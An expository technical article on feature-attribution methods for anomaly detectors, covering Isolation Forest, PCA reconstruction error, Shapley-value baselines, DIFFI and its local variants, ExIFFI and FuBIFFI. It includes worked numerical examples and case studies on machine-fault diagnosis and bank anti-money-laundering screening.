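# Explaining Anomaly Detectors: Methods Built for One Detector and Methods That Work on Any

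## How anomaly detectors score data and what an explanation must add

Anomaly detection means finding data points that differ markedly from the rest of a dataset. Banks use it to detect fraud and factories to detect failing equipment. In tabular data, each data point is a row, such as one payment or one set of machine readings, and each column is a feature. An anomaly detector gives every row a single number, called its anomaly score, which is higher for more unusual rows. The user picks a threshold, and any row that scores above it counts as an alert.

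Many detectors are unsupervised, meaning they learn from rows nobody has labelled as normal or anomalous. Some learn from an ordinary sample with a few anomalies mixed in, while others need a reference sample of normal operation. Diop points out in *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) that the most common ones return a score without showing which features drive it. Explanation methods try to identify those features. Some use the internals of one kind of detector, while others need only a detector's scores on chosen inputs.

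### A score without reasons

*A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (Sipple and Youssef, 2022) describes a fault in a ventilation unit that controls airflow and heating in part of an office building. The unit's 12 readings include the measured temperature and airflow and the targets for both. After its temperature sensor began to fail intermittently, the measured airflow during business hours was well above its target, the hot water valve was around 100% open, and the air in that part of the building was colder than it should have been.

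A technician who receives only a score of 0.97 for this unit can't tell whether to check the valve, the damper or a sensor, and may have thousands of other devices to look after. False alarms make this worse, since sorting them out can take so long that the detector is no longer worth running. A list of the odd readings at least gives the technician a place to start. Explanations also help operators of payment systems judge how critical an alert is and choose how to respond, according to *A Feature Engineering Approach for Business Impact-Oriented Failure Detection* (2025).

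Sometimes knowing why a detector raised an alert is enough to dismiss it. Yepmo, in *Anomaly Explanation*, gives the example of a detector that flags a temperature of 35 degrees Celsius as excessive. Anyone who learns that the temperature caused the alert, and knows the reading was taken during a French summer, can discard the alert.

### Why missing labels make checking hard

When labels exist, researchers usually evaluate detectors with ROC-AUC or F1. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal point, so random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alerts that are real anomalies) and recall (the share of real anomalies that raise an alert), so it depends on the score threshold for raising an alert.

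Both measures require labels, and people usually choose an unsupervised detector because they have none. Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2020) argue in *Interpretable Anomaly Detection with DIFFI* that users must then either trust the detector blindly or not use it. They hope explanations can partly fill this gap, because an expert has some reason to trust a detector if its important features match what the expert already knows.

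Explanations are even harder to check, because this requires labels for the responsible features as well as the anomalous rows. Sipple and Youssef knew of no standard datasets with such labels. They had expert technicians mark the relevant readings for each fault, and gave every marked reading equal weight because the technicians found ranking them impractical.

An explanation may agree with the expert about what is wrong with the machine, or it may correctly describe what the detector responds to. The second property is called faithfulness, and an explanation can have it even when the detector is bad. An explanation must be faithful to be useful for checking the detector itself. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) recommends explanations as an extra check when the test data are not representative, since ordinary test scores can then mislead.

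### Isolation Forest

Isolation Forest, which Fei Tony Liu and two colleagues published in 2008, is one of the most widely used detectors. It relies on anomalies being few and different, which makes them easy to separate from the rest of the data. Liu (2011), in *Anomaly detection using isolation*, stresses that the method needs no distances or densities, which makes it fast.

1. Draw a random subsample of $\psi$ rows.
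2. Pick a feature at random, then pick a split value at random between that feature's lowest and highest values in the subsample. Rows below the value go left and the others go right.
3. Repeat step 2 inside each part until a part holds a single row (or identical rows), or until the tree reaches a depth limit of $\log_2 \psi$, rounded up.
4. Build many such trees, each on a new subsample.

By default, *IsolationForest* in the open-source machine learning package Weka builds 100 trees from subsamples of 256 points, which limits each tree's depth to 8.

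To score a row $x$, the forest sends it down every tree and counts the splits it passes through on the way to its leaf. That count is the path length. With $\bar h(x)$ for the mean path length over all trees, the score is

$$s(x) = 2^{-\bar h(x)/c(\psi)}, \qquad c(\psi) = 2H(\psi-1) - \frac{2(\psi-1)}{\psi},$$

where $H(k)$ is the harmonic number $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k$, roughly $\ln k + 0.577$. The quantity $c(\psi)$ is the path length to expect on average in a tree grown from $\psi$ rows. Cao, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms*, trace it to binary search trees, a standard data structure with the same shape, for which the average length of an unsuccessful search has this formula.

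For subsamples of 256, $H(255)$ is about 6.118, so $c$ is about $12.237 - 1.992 = 10.24$. A row with a mean path of 4 scores $2^{-4/10.24}$, or about 0.76. A row with a mean path of 10.24 scores 0.5, and longer paths give lower scores. The average path exceeds the depth limit of 8 because of a correction that *A Meta-level Analysis of Online Anomaly Detectors* (2022) mentions in a footnote. When a leaf still holds several rows, the algorithm adjusts the path length using $c$ of the leaf's size, as an estimate of the splits it skipped. A leaf at depth 8 with ten rows adds a little under 4, for a path of about 12.

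An Isolation Forest's score depends only on how many splits a row passes through, so it doesn't show which features those splits used. A feature's appearance in a tree isn't informative by itself either, because an Isolation Forest picks the feature for each split at random, whereas a random forest classifier picks one that separates the classes well. Carletti and colleagues instead based their DIFFI method on how deep the splits are and how unevenly they divide the data.

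Each split uses one feature, so the cuts always run parallel to the axes. Cao and colleagues note that such cuts can hide anomalies that line up with a cluster of normal points along an axis, and they describe variants that cut along slanted planes.

### Reconstruction error in principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) handles relations between features directly. It finds the directions in which the training data vary most and keeps only the first few. A PCA detector compresses each row to its coordinates along those directions, rebuilds the row from them, and measures what went missing. Takeishi (2019), in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, writes the reconstruction error as

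$$e(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} (\hat x_i - x_i)^2, \qquad \hat x = W(W^{\mathsf T}W)^{-1}W^{\mathsf T}x,$$

for $d$ features centred on zero, where the columns of $W$ are the directions kept. A row that follows the usual correlations comes back nearly intact. One that breaks them comes back changed, and the error is its anomaly score.

Two temperature probes, A and B, are mounted side by side. Their readings, $a$ and $b$, are rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. PCA with one direction rebuilds each reading as the mean of the two, so the error is $(a-b)^2/2$, which averages 0.1 over normal rows. If A reads 1 and B reads −1, each value is ordinary alone, but the error is 2. This is a correlation anomaly, meaning that the features are unusual only in combination.

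The error is a sum over features, but Takeishi warns against treating each term as that feature's contribution to the anomaly, because a large error on one feature may come from a fault in another. For example, if probe A jumps from 0 to 2 while probe B stays at 0, PCA reconstructs both values as 1. Each probe then has an error of 1, so B accounts for half the total even though it never moved.

### The Shapley value

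Many explainers divide the score with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out what a group produces together. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, introduce it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. For a detector, the features take the place of the employees and the anomaly score takes the place of the profit. Let $D$ be the set of all $d$ features, and let the value function $v(S)$ be the score when only the features in $S$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

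$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

If the features are revealed one at a time, $\varphi_i$ is the average change in the score when feature $i$ appears, taken over all possible orders. The fraction in the formula is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$.

Three properties explain much of the Shapley value's appeal. Efficiency means the values add up to $v(D) - v(\varnothing)$, the difference between the actual score and the score with nothing known. Symmetry means two features get equal values if they make the same difference to every set of other features. The dummy property means a feature that never changes $v$ gets a value of zero.

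Calculating Shapley values exactly takes a lot of computation, because 12 readings have 4,096 subsets and each additional reading doubles that number. Methods such as KernelSHAP therefore estimate the values from a sample of subsets.

Shapley explanations also depend on the scale of the anomaly score, because Shapley values divide the score itself among the features. Two detectors that rank every row identically can therefore receive different explanations. They would still have the same ROC-AUC, since, as Diop notes, rescaling the scores doesn't change ROC-AUC if the rows stay in the same order.

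### What to put in place of an unknown feature

A detector that expects 12 readings cannot run on five, so computing $v(S)$ requires substitute values for the seven unknown readings. There are three common ways to choose them.

- A fixed reference value, such as zero or the average.
- An average of the score over background data, which are reference rows that supply values for the unknown features. This ignores any correlation between known and unknown features, and its usual name is the marginal approach.
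- An average over the values that the unknown features plausibly take given the known ones, which is the conditional approach.

The choice matters a great deal. In the two-probe example, A reads 2, B reads 0 and the score is 2. We assume that normal readings follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution.

| Stand-in for the unknown probe | Neither known | Only A known | Only B known | Both known | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B |
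|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value of 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Marginal average | 0.10 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.95 | −0.05 |
| Conditional average | 0.10 | 0.115 | 0.095 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The first two methods attribute the anomaly to A, and the third attributes it almost equally to both probes. The third result is reasonable, because a reading of 2 on A is not unusual if B is probably around 1.8, and the anomaly appears only when both readings are known. With two probes, the readings alone are not enough to determine which one is broken.

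With only A known, the marginal average is 2.50, which is higher than the score of the anomaly itself. This average pairs A's reading of 2 with B values from unrelated rows, and many of those pairs would almost never occur in reality. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) makes the general point that this kind of replacement can produce implausible data. This matters especially for anomaly detection because detectors are designed to give such data high scores.

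The conditional approach avoids impossible rows but can credit a feature that the model never uses. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives an example in which the model computes $y^2$ and ignores $x$. For a rare row where $x$ and $y$ both equal 5, conditional averaging assigns 11.25 to each feature, because knowing $x$ is enough to identify the row in the example's data. The dummy property still holds for the value function but not for the model, although most readers would assume it applied to the model. Conditional averages are also hard to estimate, since few background rows match a given row on several continuous features.

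Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a fixed reference, but the values it produces can depend on how a feature is coded. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a linear model takes sex as one input, and the reference is zero for every feature. Being male gets a value of 0 if men are coded as 0, and −10 if they are coded as 1, although the two models are equivalent. Chen and colleagues favour the two averaging approaches, each for a different purpose. Marginal averages show which inputs the model's formula uses, while conditional averages show what information it draws on, directly or through correlated features. For debugging a detector, marginal averages seem the more natural choice.

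### Kinds of explanation

A post hoc method explains a detector after training, without changing it. Model-specific post hoc methods use the internal structure of one kind of detector and work only for that kind. Examples include DIFFI and Takeishi's method, which computes Shapley values from the covariance model behind PCA. A model-agnostic method, such as KernelSHAP, needs only the detector's inputs and outputs, and sometimes its threshold. KernelSHAP works on any detector but requires running the detector many extra times.

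Some detectors have a built-in explanation because they calculate evidence for each feature while computing the score, so they need no separate explainer. ECOD, for example, measures how far out in the tail of its distribution each feature value lies. Diop classes PCA as lacking a built-in explanation, even though PCA's error is a sum over features. That classification is fair, given what happened to probe B.

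Explanations also differ in scope. The technician repairing a ventilation unit needs a local explanation, which covers a single row. An engineer who suspects that the detector relies on a meaningless column, such as a serial number, needs a global explanation, which describes the detector's behaviour over many rows.

### Attribution and cause

Feature attribution gives each feature a share of the anomaly score, but it does not identify what went wrong. In the ventilation unit, the temperature sensor was faulty, and abnormal airflow was one of the visible symptoms. A perfectly faithful explanation could still rank airflow first and lead the technician to check the wrong part.

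Even when the attribution picks out the right variable, the remedy may be unclear. Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, point out that an odd pressure reading in a plant may mean a faulty sensor, which needs recalibration, or a real change in the process, which may need someone to intervene. They distinguish the two by whether the anomaly also affects whatever depends on pressure, which happens only if the pressure really changed.

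The most extreme variable is also not necessarily the root cause. Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues (2019), in *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers*, consider a variable $Y$ that equals its cause $X$ plus random noise, where $X$ and the noise both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone sets $X$ to 2 and the noise is 1, so $Y$ is 3. $Y$ is then about 2.1 of its own standard deviations from its mean, while $X$ is 2 from its mean, so $Y$ looks like the stronger outlier. But noise of 1 or more occurs about 16% of the time, so $Y$ is not unusual given the value of $X$. Janzing and colleagues determine this by comparing each variable with what its causes would predict. This requires a causal graph, a map of which variables influence which, and an anomaly detector does not provide one.

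## Feature importance from the depth of Isolation Forest splits

DIFFI (Depth-based Isolation Forest Feature Importance) finds which features matter to an Isolation Forest by following rows down its trees. The original version is global and ranks the features over the training data. A later version, Local-DIFFI, explains a single anomaly. Both are post hoc methods, and neither needs substitute values for unknown features.

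Carletti and colleagues start from two premises about splits on an important feature:

- They isolate anomalies close to the root, while normal rows end up near the bottom of the tree.
- They divide the anomalies very unevenly, and ideally do nothing to separate normal rows from one another.

The global method measures the first property with the depth of each row's leaf and the second with an imbalance coefficient for each split.

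### The global method

DIFFI has no labels, so it first predicts which rows are anomalies. It does this separately in every tree, using only the subsample from which that tree grew. It scores each row by its path length in that tree alone and compares the score with a threshold, so a row can be a predicted outlier in one tree and a predicted inlier in another. Using only the subsample keeps the computation from growing with the training set and keeps the importances from depending on how well a tree handles rows outside its subsample.

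The next step is the imbalance coefficient. Suppose $n$ rows reach split $v$, and $n_l$ of them go left and $n_r$ go right. If all of them go the same way, the split is useless and its coefficient is 0. Otherwise, the coefficient depends on the larger group's share of the rows, $a = \max(n_l, n_r)/n$:

$$\lambda(v) = 0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{a - a_{\min}}{a_{\max} - a_{\min}},$$

where $a_{\min}$ and $a_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest shares possible for $n$ rows when neither side is empty. With 10 rows, a 5–5 split gets 0.5, a 7–3 split gets 0.75, and a 9–1 split, which isolates a row, gets 1. The scaling removes an accident of arithmetic. Eleven rows can't split more evenly than 6–5, a share of about 0.545, which would otherwise look more uneven than 5–5 just because 11 is odd. With the scaling, both get 0.5.

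DIFFI computes this coefficient twice for every split, once among the predicted outliers ($\lambda_O$) and once among the predicted inliers ($\lambda_I$). It then follows each predicted outlier $x$ down tree $t$. At every split on the way, it adds

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{h_t(x)}\,\lambda_O(v)$$

to the running total of the feature used there. It does the same for the inliers with $\lambda_I$ and a separate set of totals. The depth $h_t(x)$ is that of the row's leaf, so a split near the root and a split near the leaf get the same depth weight. Carletti and colleagues reason that a split which looks poor by itself may still rearrange the rows so that later splits can isolate the anomaly quickly.

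Finally, DIFFI divides each feature's total by the number of times the feature appeared in the updates, and takes a ratio:

$$\text{importance} = \frac{I_O / C_O}{I_I / C_I}.$$

$I_O$ and $I_I$ are the feature's totals for outliers and inliers, and $C_O$ and $C_I$ are the numbers of times it appears on their paths. If a feature averages 0.30 per appearance on outlier paths and 0.08 on inlier paths, its importance is 3.75. A feature that averages 0.30 and 0.15 has an importance of 2, because splits on it also help isolate normal rows.

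Because outliers and inliers are counted separately, a split can isolate an outlier and still add nothing to its feature's outlier total. Suppose a node holds one predicted outlier and 50 inliers, and the next split isolates the outlier. One side of the split then has no outliers, so $\lambda_O$ is 0, but the split still raises the count of the feature's appearances. The coefficient describes how a split divides anomalies from each other, not how well it separates them from normal rows. If a subsample contains only one predicted outlier, the whole tree adds nothing to the outlier totals. The global method therefore seems best suited to data with at least several anomalies per subsample.

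A ratio of 1 has no special meaning either, so the ratios are informative only when compared between features. Predicted outliers have short paths by definition, which raises the ratio for every feature, while the zeros just described lower it.

### Local-DIFFI

Much of this machinery is unavailable for a single row. Imbalance describes how a split divides a group, so Local-DIFFI drops the coefficient. It also drops everything that concerns inliers, including the final ratio, because it explains one predicted outlier at a time. That leaves the depth of the leaf and the count of appearances. At every split on the row's path through tree $t$, the feature used there receives

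$$\Delta_{\text{loc}} = \frac{1}{h_t(x)} - \frac{1}{h_{\max}},$$

where $h_{\max}$ is the depth limit. The feature's importance is the average of these amounts over all its appearances in the forest. Carletti and colleagues subtract $1/h_{\max}$ because a row that reaches the depth limit may still share its leaf with others. Since the forest has not isolated it there, they want that path to add nothing.

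Take a forest of three trees with a depth limit of 8, and a point that follows these paths:

| Tree | Depth of leaf | Features on the path | Amount added at each split |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | f1, f2 | 1/2 − 1/8 = 0.375 |
| B | 4 | f3, f2, f3, f1 | 1/4 − 1/8 = 0.125 |
| C | 8 | f2 and f3, four times each | 1/8 − 1/8 = 0 |

The totals and averages are then:

| Feature | Total | Appearances | Importance |
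|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0.375 + 0.125 = 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| f2 | 0.375 + 0.125 + 0 = 0.5 | 6 | 0.083 |
| f3 | 0.125 + 0.125 + 0 = 0.25 | 6 | 0.042 |

f1 and f2 would tie on totals alone. The difference comes from Tree C, where f2 appeared four times and the forest still failed to isolate the point before the depth limit. Without the division, a feature could rank higher just because the forest happened to draw it more often.

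Subtracting $1/h_{\max}$ lowers every feature's average by the same amount, so it changes their proportions but not their ranking. Without it, the three importances would be 0.375, 0.208 and 0.167, each 0.125 higher, and f1 would be 1.8 times as important as f2 instead of three times.

### What the local formula leaves out

Local-DIFFI gives every split on a path the same credit, regardless of how much each one helped isolate the point. In Tree A, the split on f1 might have removed six of the 256 rows and the split on f2 another 249, and both features would still receive 0.375. Features get different scores only because some tend to appear on shorter paths than others.

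This method works well when one feature is clearly responsible. Suppose a row has ten features and is extreme only on f1, so that any split on f1 isolates it immediately and no other split does. With a depth limit of 8, the importance of f1 approaches 0.27 as the number of trees grows, and the importance of each other feature approaches 0.03. The other features receive some credit when they are split before f1 on a short path, but they also account for every split on the long paths where f1 was never chosen.

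Split-depth importance works badly when a row is extreme on every feature. If a split on any feature would isolate the row immediately, every path has length 1 and every feature that appears gets the same score, 0.875. The ranking is then uninformative, even though the row is an obvious anomaly.

Sharing the credit is partly justified for correlation anomalies. In the earlier example of two temperature probes that normally agree, a row with A at 1 and B at −1 is ordinary on each probe alone. Isolating it usually takes splits on both probes, so crediting only the last split would be wrong. But Local-DIFFI gives the same credit to an irrelevant third feature if it is also on the path.

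The formula also doesn't use the split thresholds. A technician who sees a high importance for airflow can't tell from it whether the airflow was too high or too low, although the forest's splits contain that information. The technician has to compare the reading with normal ones to find out.

The importances are best read as a ranking. They don't add up to the anomaly score, whereas Shapley values add up to the difference between a score and its baseline. In the example, the importances sum to 0.375. If the subsamples had 256 rows and the point was alone in its leaf in all three trees, its mean path length would be 4.67 and its score about 0.73. The importances also can't be negative, so a feature that made the point look more normal gets a low value.

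Finally, Local-DIFFI uses the plain depth of the leaf, whereas the anomaly score adds a correction for leaves that still hold several rows. If two points reach the depth limit, one in a leaf with one other row and the other in a leaf with 50 others, their path lengths differ in the score, but neither path contributes to the explanation. This makes the explanation slightly less faithful, but only for paths that carry little information about why a point is unusual.

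### Noise from random splits

Dividing by the number of appearances removes the advantage of frequently drawn features, but it leaves rarely drawn ones with unreliable averages. If we add a fourth tree to the example, and it isolates the point at depth 2 with splits on f4 and f1, then f4 gets an importance of 0.375 from that single appearance and moves ahead of f1, which now has 0.29.

The reliability of Local-DIFFI's scores depends on how many splits each feature gets, which rises with the number of trees and falls with the number of features. Suppose a forest of 100 trees isolates an anomaly at an average depth of 4, which gives Local-DIFFI 400 splits. Each feature appears about 40 times if there are ten features, and about four times if there are 100. With 500 features, roughly 45% never appear on the point's paths, so the formula gives zero divided by zero for them. These counts overstate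 the evidence, because splits on the same path share one depth and so aren't independent. Stronger anomalies have shorter paths and so provide even fewer splits.

For global rankings, Carletti and colleagues reduce the noise by training five forests on the same data with different random seeds. In each forest, the feature ranked $r$ out of $p$ receives $1 - \log r/\log p$ points, and they add up each feature's points across the forests. With 100 features, first place gets 1 point, second place 0.85 and tenth place 0.5, so the total depends mostly on the top of each ranking. They use these totals to select features.

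A user could average local importances over several forests in the same way, but the result would describe how Isolation Forests typically treat the row rather than how the one that produced the alert treated it. Growing more trees in that forest avoids this problem because it makes both the score and its explanation more stable.

### Diagnosing machine faults

*An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approach for Unsupervised Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Brito, Susto and colleagues, 2021) used feature rankings to diagnose faults in rotating machinery without labelled examples. Engineers already know that many faults cause vibration at characteristic frequencies. For example, a defect in a bearing's outer ring causes vibration at the rate the balls pass over it. If each such frequency has its own feature, the most important feature for an anomaly points to the fault.

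Brito and colleagues used bearing data from a test that ran until the bearing failed, with a defect in the outer ring. Two of the five features, the overall vibration level and a measure of how spiky the signal is, only show that something is wrong. The other three correspond to the outer ring, the inner ring and the balls. To diagnose the fault, they dropped the two general features from each ranking and chose the part corresponding to the highest remaining feature.

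For their main results, they used SHAP, the family of Shapley-based explainers that includes KernelSHAP. With an Isolation Forest as the detector, SHAP ranked the outer-ring feature highest for 99.57% of the samples. They then tried Local-DIFFI as a faster replacement, and it took about an eighth to a seventh of the time. Local-DIFFI also ranked the outer-ring feature highest overall, but for some samples it ranked the inner ring or the balls higher and so gave the wrong diagnosis.

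The second dataset came from a two-stage gearbox with damage in the first stage, and the aim was to identify the damaged stage. Local-DIFFI again made more errors than SHAP, ranking second-stage features near the top more often. The third dataset covered unbalance, misalignment and looseness, which can raise vibration at the same frequencies. Since no single feature identifies those faults, Brito and colleagues proposed giving the full ranking to a specialist. Both explainers most often ranked vibration at the rotation speed first.

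The figures in Brito and colleagues' paper suggest only modest agreement between the two methods' rankings, although they conclude that the rankings are similar. They report Kendall tau values of 0.348 for the bearing, 0.127 for the gearbox and 0.455 for the mechanical faults. They call these values distances, but they describe the gearbox rankings, which have the lowest value, as the least alike. The values therefore seem to be correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. If so, the two methods put about 67%, 56% and 73% of feature pairs in the same order, compared with an expected 50% for random rankings.

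They attribute the weaker results of Local-DIFFI to noise from the forest's random splits. That is probably part of the explanation, but with only five features in the bearing data and 100 trees in the forest, each feature should have appeared at least about 20 times. Local-DIFFI also gives equal credit to every feature on a path, which may matter more. A badly damaged bearing is likely to be extreme on several features at once, which shortens all the paths and leaves little difference between the features' importances.

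### Crediting the splits that isolate the point

Bergþórsdóttir (2020), in *Local Explanation Methods for Isolation Forest*, addresses the equal-credit problem directly. The thesis introduces MI-Local-DIFFI, where MI stands for "multiple indicator". Bergþórsdóttir built it from an earlier global version of DIFFI to explain possible money-laundering cases at a bank, and Local-DIFFI appeared only as the thesis was nearing completion. The method multiplies three weights for each split on the anomaly's path:

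- **Path length.** The weight is 1 for a path of length 1 and falls in a straight line to a minimum of 0.1 for paths of about average length. (The equation printed in the thesis runs the other way, but the text and the code agree with this description.)
- **Split proportion.** If $q$ rows reach the split and $q_o$ of them, including the anomaly, continue on the anomaly's side, the weight is $1 - (q_o - 1)/(q - 2)$. A split that isolates the anomaly gets 1, and a split that removes only one other row gets 0.
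- **Split interval.** If the anomaly's side covers a share $s$ of the feature's range at that node, the weight is $1.5 - 1/(s+1)$, which lies between 0.5 and 1.

The third weight uses the split threshold, which Local-DIFFI ignores. An anomaly that is alone in half of a feature's range lies far from all other rows, but being alone in a thin slice at the edge is weak evidence, because such a slice would contain few rows anyway.

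In the version of Tree A above, f1 removes six of 256 rows and f2 removes the other 249. Suppose the anomaly's side covers 90% of the range at the first split and 60% at the second, and the path weight is 0.9 for both. Multiplying the three weights gives about 0.02 for f1 and 0.79 for f2, whereas Local-DIFFI gives the two features equal credit.

If a feature appears several times on one path, MI-Local-DIFFI keeps only the split with the best proportion. Bergþórsdóttir chose this rule because even an important feature can produce a useless split when the random threshold falls in the wrong place. Averaging the splits instead gave worse explanations. The method then averages each feature's results over the trees where that feature appeared on the path. Bergþórsdóttir also tested a weight for the depth of the split itself, but dropped it because it made no difference. Features come up in random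 order, so the decisive split can just as easily come last as first.

Local-DIFFI needs only the forest and the row being explained. To compute these weights, MI-Local-DIFFI also needs information about how the training rows moved through each tree, but it still doesn't show whether a value was too high or too low.

Bergþórsdóttir compared the two methods on three kinds of data. The first was an artificial dataset from Carletti and colleagues, with two relevant features and four noise features. Both methods identified the relevant features. For anomalies that were equally extreme on both, MI-Local-DIFFI split the top rank between the two features more evenly than Local-DIFFI, which favoured one. The second dataset contained chemical measurements of glass, where barium and aluminium should distinguish headlamp glass from window glass. Both methods ranked those two elements highest, though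 MI-Local-DIFFI did so somewhat more consistently.

The third comparison used artificial data with anomalies that stand out only in combinations of two to five features, and MI-Local-DIFFI again identified the responsible features more accurately. However, Bergþórsdóttir had chosen the three weights by their performance on five datasets of this kind, on which Isolation Forest detected the anomalies well. This gives MI-Local-DIFFI an advantage, so the result needs confirmation on data not used to design the method.

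### A trial on bank customers

Bergþórsdóttir then applied the method at Triodos Bank in the Netherlands, with 45 features describing about 25,000 business customers and 100,000 private ones. Each tree used all the customers in its group instead of a small subsample, because a tree can't split on a feature whose values are all zero. Almost nobody made cryptocurrency transactions, for example, so a sample of 256 customers would often include no one who did.

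The explanations served as a filter before anyone reviewed the cases. Bergþórsdóttir removed customers whom the bank's existing rules had already flagged, and then those whose three most important features all concerned amounts below 1,000 euros. An anti-money-laundering expert reviewed 41 of the remaining customers:

| Expert's assessment | Customers |
|---|---|
| Not interesting | 18 |
| Unusual behaviour that could help improve the existing system | 8 |
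| Possible review of the customer's risk class | 11 |
| Possible report of suspicious activity | 4 |

None of the four possible reports led to a filing after further investigation, though the bank moved some customers to a higher risk class. The expert found the explanations very helpful, both for dismissing harmless cases quickly and for knowing where to start on the others. However, if the explanation of a suspicious customer wrongly points to three small amounts, the filter excludes that customer from review and nobody discovers the mistake.

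Because there was no record of which features were truly responsible, Bergþórsdóttir checked the explanations by replacing important features with their median values and scoring the customers again. Among the top 20 business anomalies, replacing the most important feature lowered the score for 18. Replacing the top three together lowered it for all 20, by between 2.1% and 37.7%. This is some evidence that the explanations are faithful to the forest. The evidence would be stronger if the test had also replaced three randomly chosen features for comparison, since setting any three of an extreme customer's values to the median is likely to make that customer look more ordinary.

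## Other ways to explain isolation-based detectors

DIFFI and its local versions can credit each split to a single feature because an ordinary Isolation Forest splits on one feature at a time. The Extended Isolation Forest, which Hariri and colleagues designed to avoid the blind spots of axis-parallel cuts, divides the data with randomly slanted planes instead. Every feature contributes to every split, so an explanation needs a rule for dividing credit among the features.

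### Sharing the credit for a slanted cut

For each split, the Extended Isolation Forest draws a random direction $v$ of length 1, with one entry per feature. It computes the weighted sum $v \cdot x$ for every row, then sends rows above a random threshold to one branch and the rest to the other. The boundary is a plane perpendicular to $v$, its normal vector. With two features, $v = (1, 0)$ gives a split on feature 1 alone, as in an ordinary Isolation Forest, while $v = (0.8, 0.6)$ gives a split that depends on both.

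Arcudi, Frizzo and colleagues (2023), in *ExIFFI and EIF+*, give a split more weight if it leaves the point with few other rows. If $n_k$ training rows reach split $k$ and $n_{k+1}$ of them continue on the point's side, the weight is $n_k/n_{k+1}$. ExIFFI (Extended Isolation Forest Feature Importance) shares this weight among the features according to the size of their entries in the normal vector, ignoring signs. It adds up the shares over all the splits on the point's paths in all trees, and divides by the sum of the entries themselves, so that a feature gains nothing from appearing more often:

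$$\text{importance}_j(x) = \frac{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n_{k+1}}\,|v_{k,j}|}{\sum_k |v_{k,j}|}.$$

Suppose a point passes through two splits:

| Split | Rows before | Rows left with the point | Weight | Normal vector | Added to feature 1 | Added to feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 20 | 2 | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Second | 20 | 1 | 20 | (0.28, 0.96) | 5.6 | 19.2 |

The totals are 7.2 and 20.4. Dividing them by 1.08 and 1.56 gives importances of about 6.7 and 13.1. Feature 2 is more important because the plane that isolated the point was tilted mostly towards that feature.

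The preprint's equation for the denominator omits the absolute values, which must be a slip. If the entries kept their signs, those for feature 2 would add up to only 0.36, and its importance would jump to about 57. In a larger forest, positive and negative entries would nearly cancel, making the result meaningless.

A single slanted cut is weak evidence of which feature makes a point anomalous. A plane with normal vector (0.6, 0.8) may isolate a point that is extreme only on feature 1, but feature 2 will still get the larger share of the importance. ExIFFI relies on many random planes, because those with normal vectors closer to the feature 1 axis isolate such a point more often. The features also need a common scale. If feature 1 varies by thousands and feature 2 by single units, feature 1 determines almost every split, but the normal vectors give both features equal weight on average.

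The global version of ExIFFI uses the same kind of outlier-to-inlier ratio as DIFFI. DIFFI gives no outlier credit to a split that separates one predicted outlier from 50 inliers, a weakness that ExIFFI fixes by counting all the rows and giving that split a weight of 51.

Arcudi and colleagues tested the global version on artificial data with six features, in which the anomalies lie along the diagonal of three of them. Those three received almost identical importances, well above the other three. The top-ranked feature varied between training runs, as it should when three features matter equally.

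### Splits of any shape

*Function Based Isolation Forest (FuBIF)* (Arcudi, Ferreri and colleagues, 2025) lets each split use a random function $f$ from a family that the user chooses. Rows with $f(x)$ below a random threshold go to one branch, and the rest go to the other. If $f$ picks out one feature, the result is an ordinary Isolation Forest, and if $f$ is a weighted sum of features, the result is the extended version. Both of these divide the data with planes, but other choices of $f$ give splits shaped like spheres, ellipsoids or paraboloids, or boundaries defined by a small neural network with random weights.

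A curved boundary has no single normal vector. FuBIF's explanation method, FuBIFFI, therefore uses the gradient of $f$, which measures how fast $f$ changes as each feature changes. A feature's share at point $x$ is

$$\frac{(\partial f/\partial x_j)^2}{\sum_i (\partial f/\partial x_i)^2}.$$

For a plane with normal vector (0.8, 0.6), the shares are 64% and 36%, a little further apart than ExIFFI's 57% and 43%. For a circle around the origin, the shares depend on the row's position. Feature 1 gets 90% for a row at (3, 1) and 10% for a row at (1, 3).

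FuBIFFI averages the shares of all training rows on the explained point's side of the split, rather than using only the share at that point. This can give credit to a feature on which the point isn't unusual. Suppose an anomaly at (3, 0) and another row at (0, 3) are the only rows outside a circular split. The average gives each feature half the credit, even though the anomaly is unusual only on feature 1.

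The weight of a split is $n_k/(n_{k+1}+1)$. The added 1 keeps the weight finite when a new point lands in a region without training rows, which can happen if the forest draws thresholds outside the range of the data. FuBIFFI then averages over each path and over the trees. It drops ExIFFI's correction for how often each feature appears, so features drawn often by chance may score too high in a small forest.

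By the usual definition, FuBIFFI is a model-specific explainer for a broad class of forests, although Arcudi and colleagues call its attributions "model-agnostic". The attributions are agnostic only within the FuBIF family, because calculating them requires the function at every split, its gradient, the point's path and the number of training rows at each node. None of these can be recovered from a detector's inputs and outputs, so FuBIFFI does not work on PCA or on a commercial detector that returns only scores.

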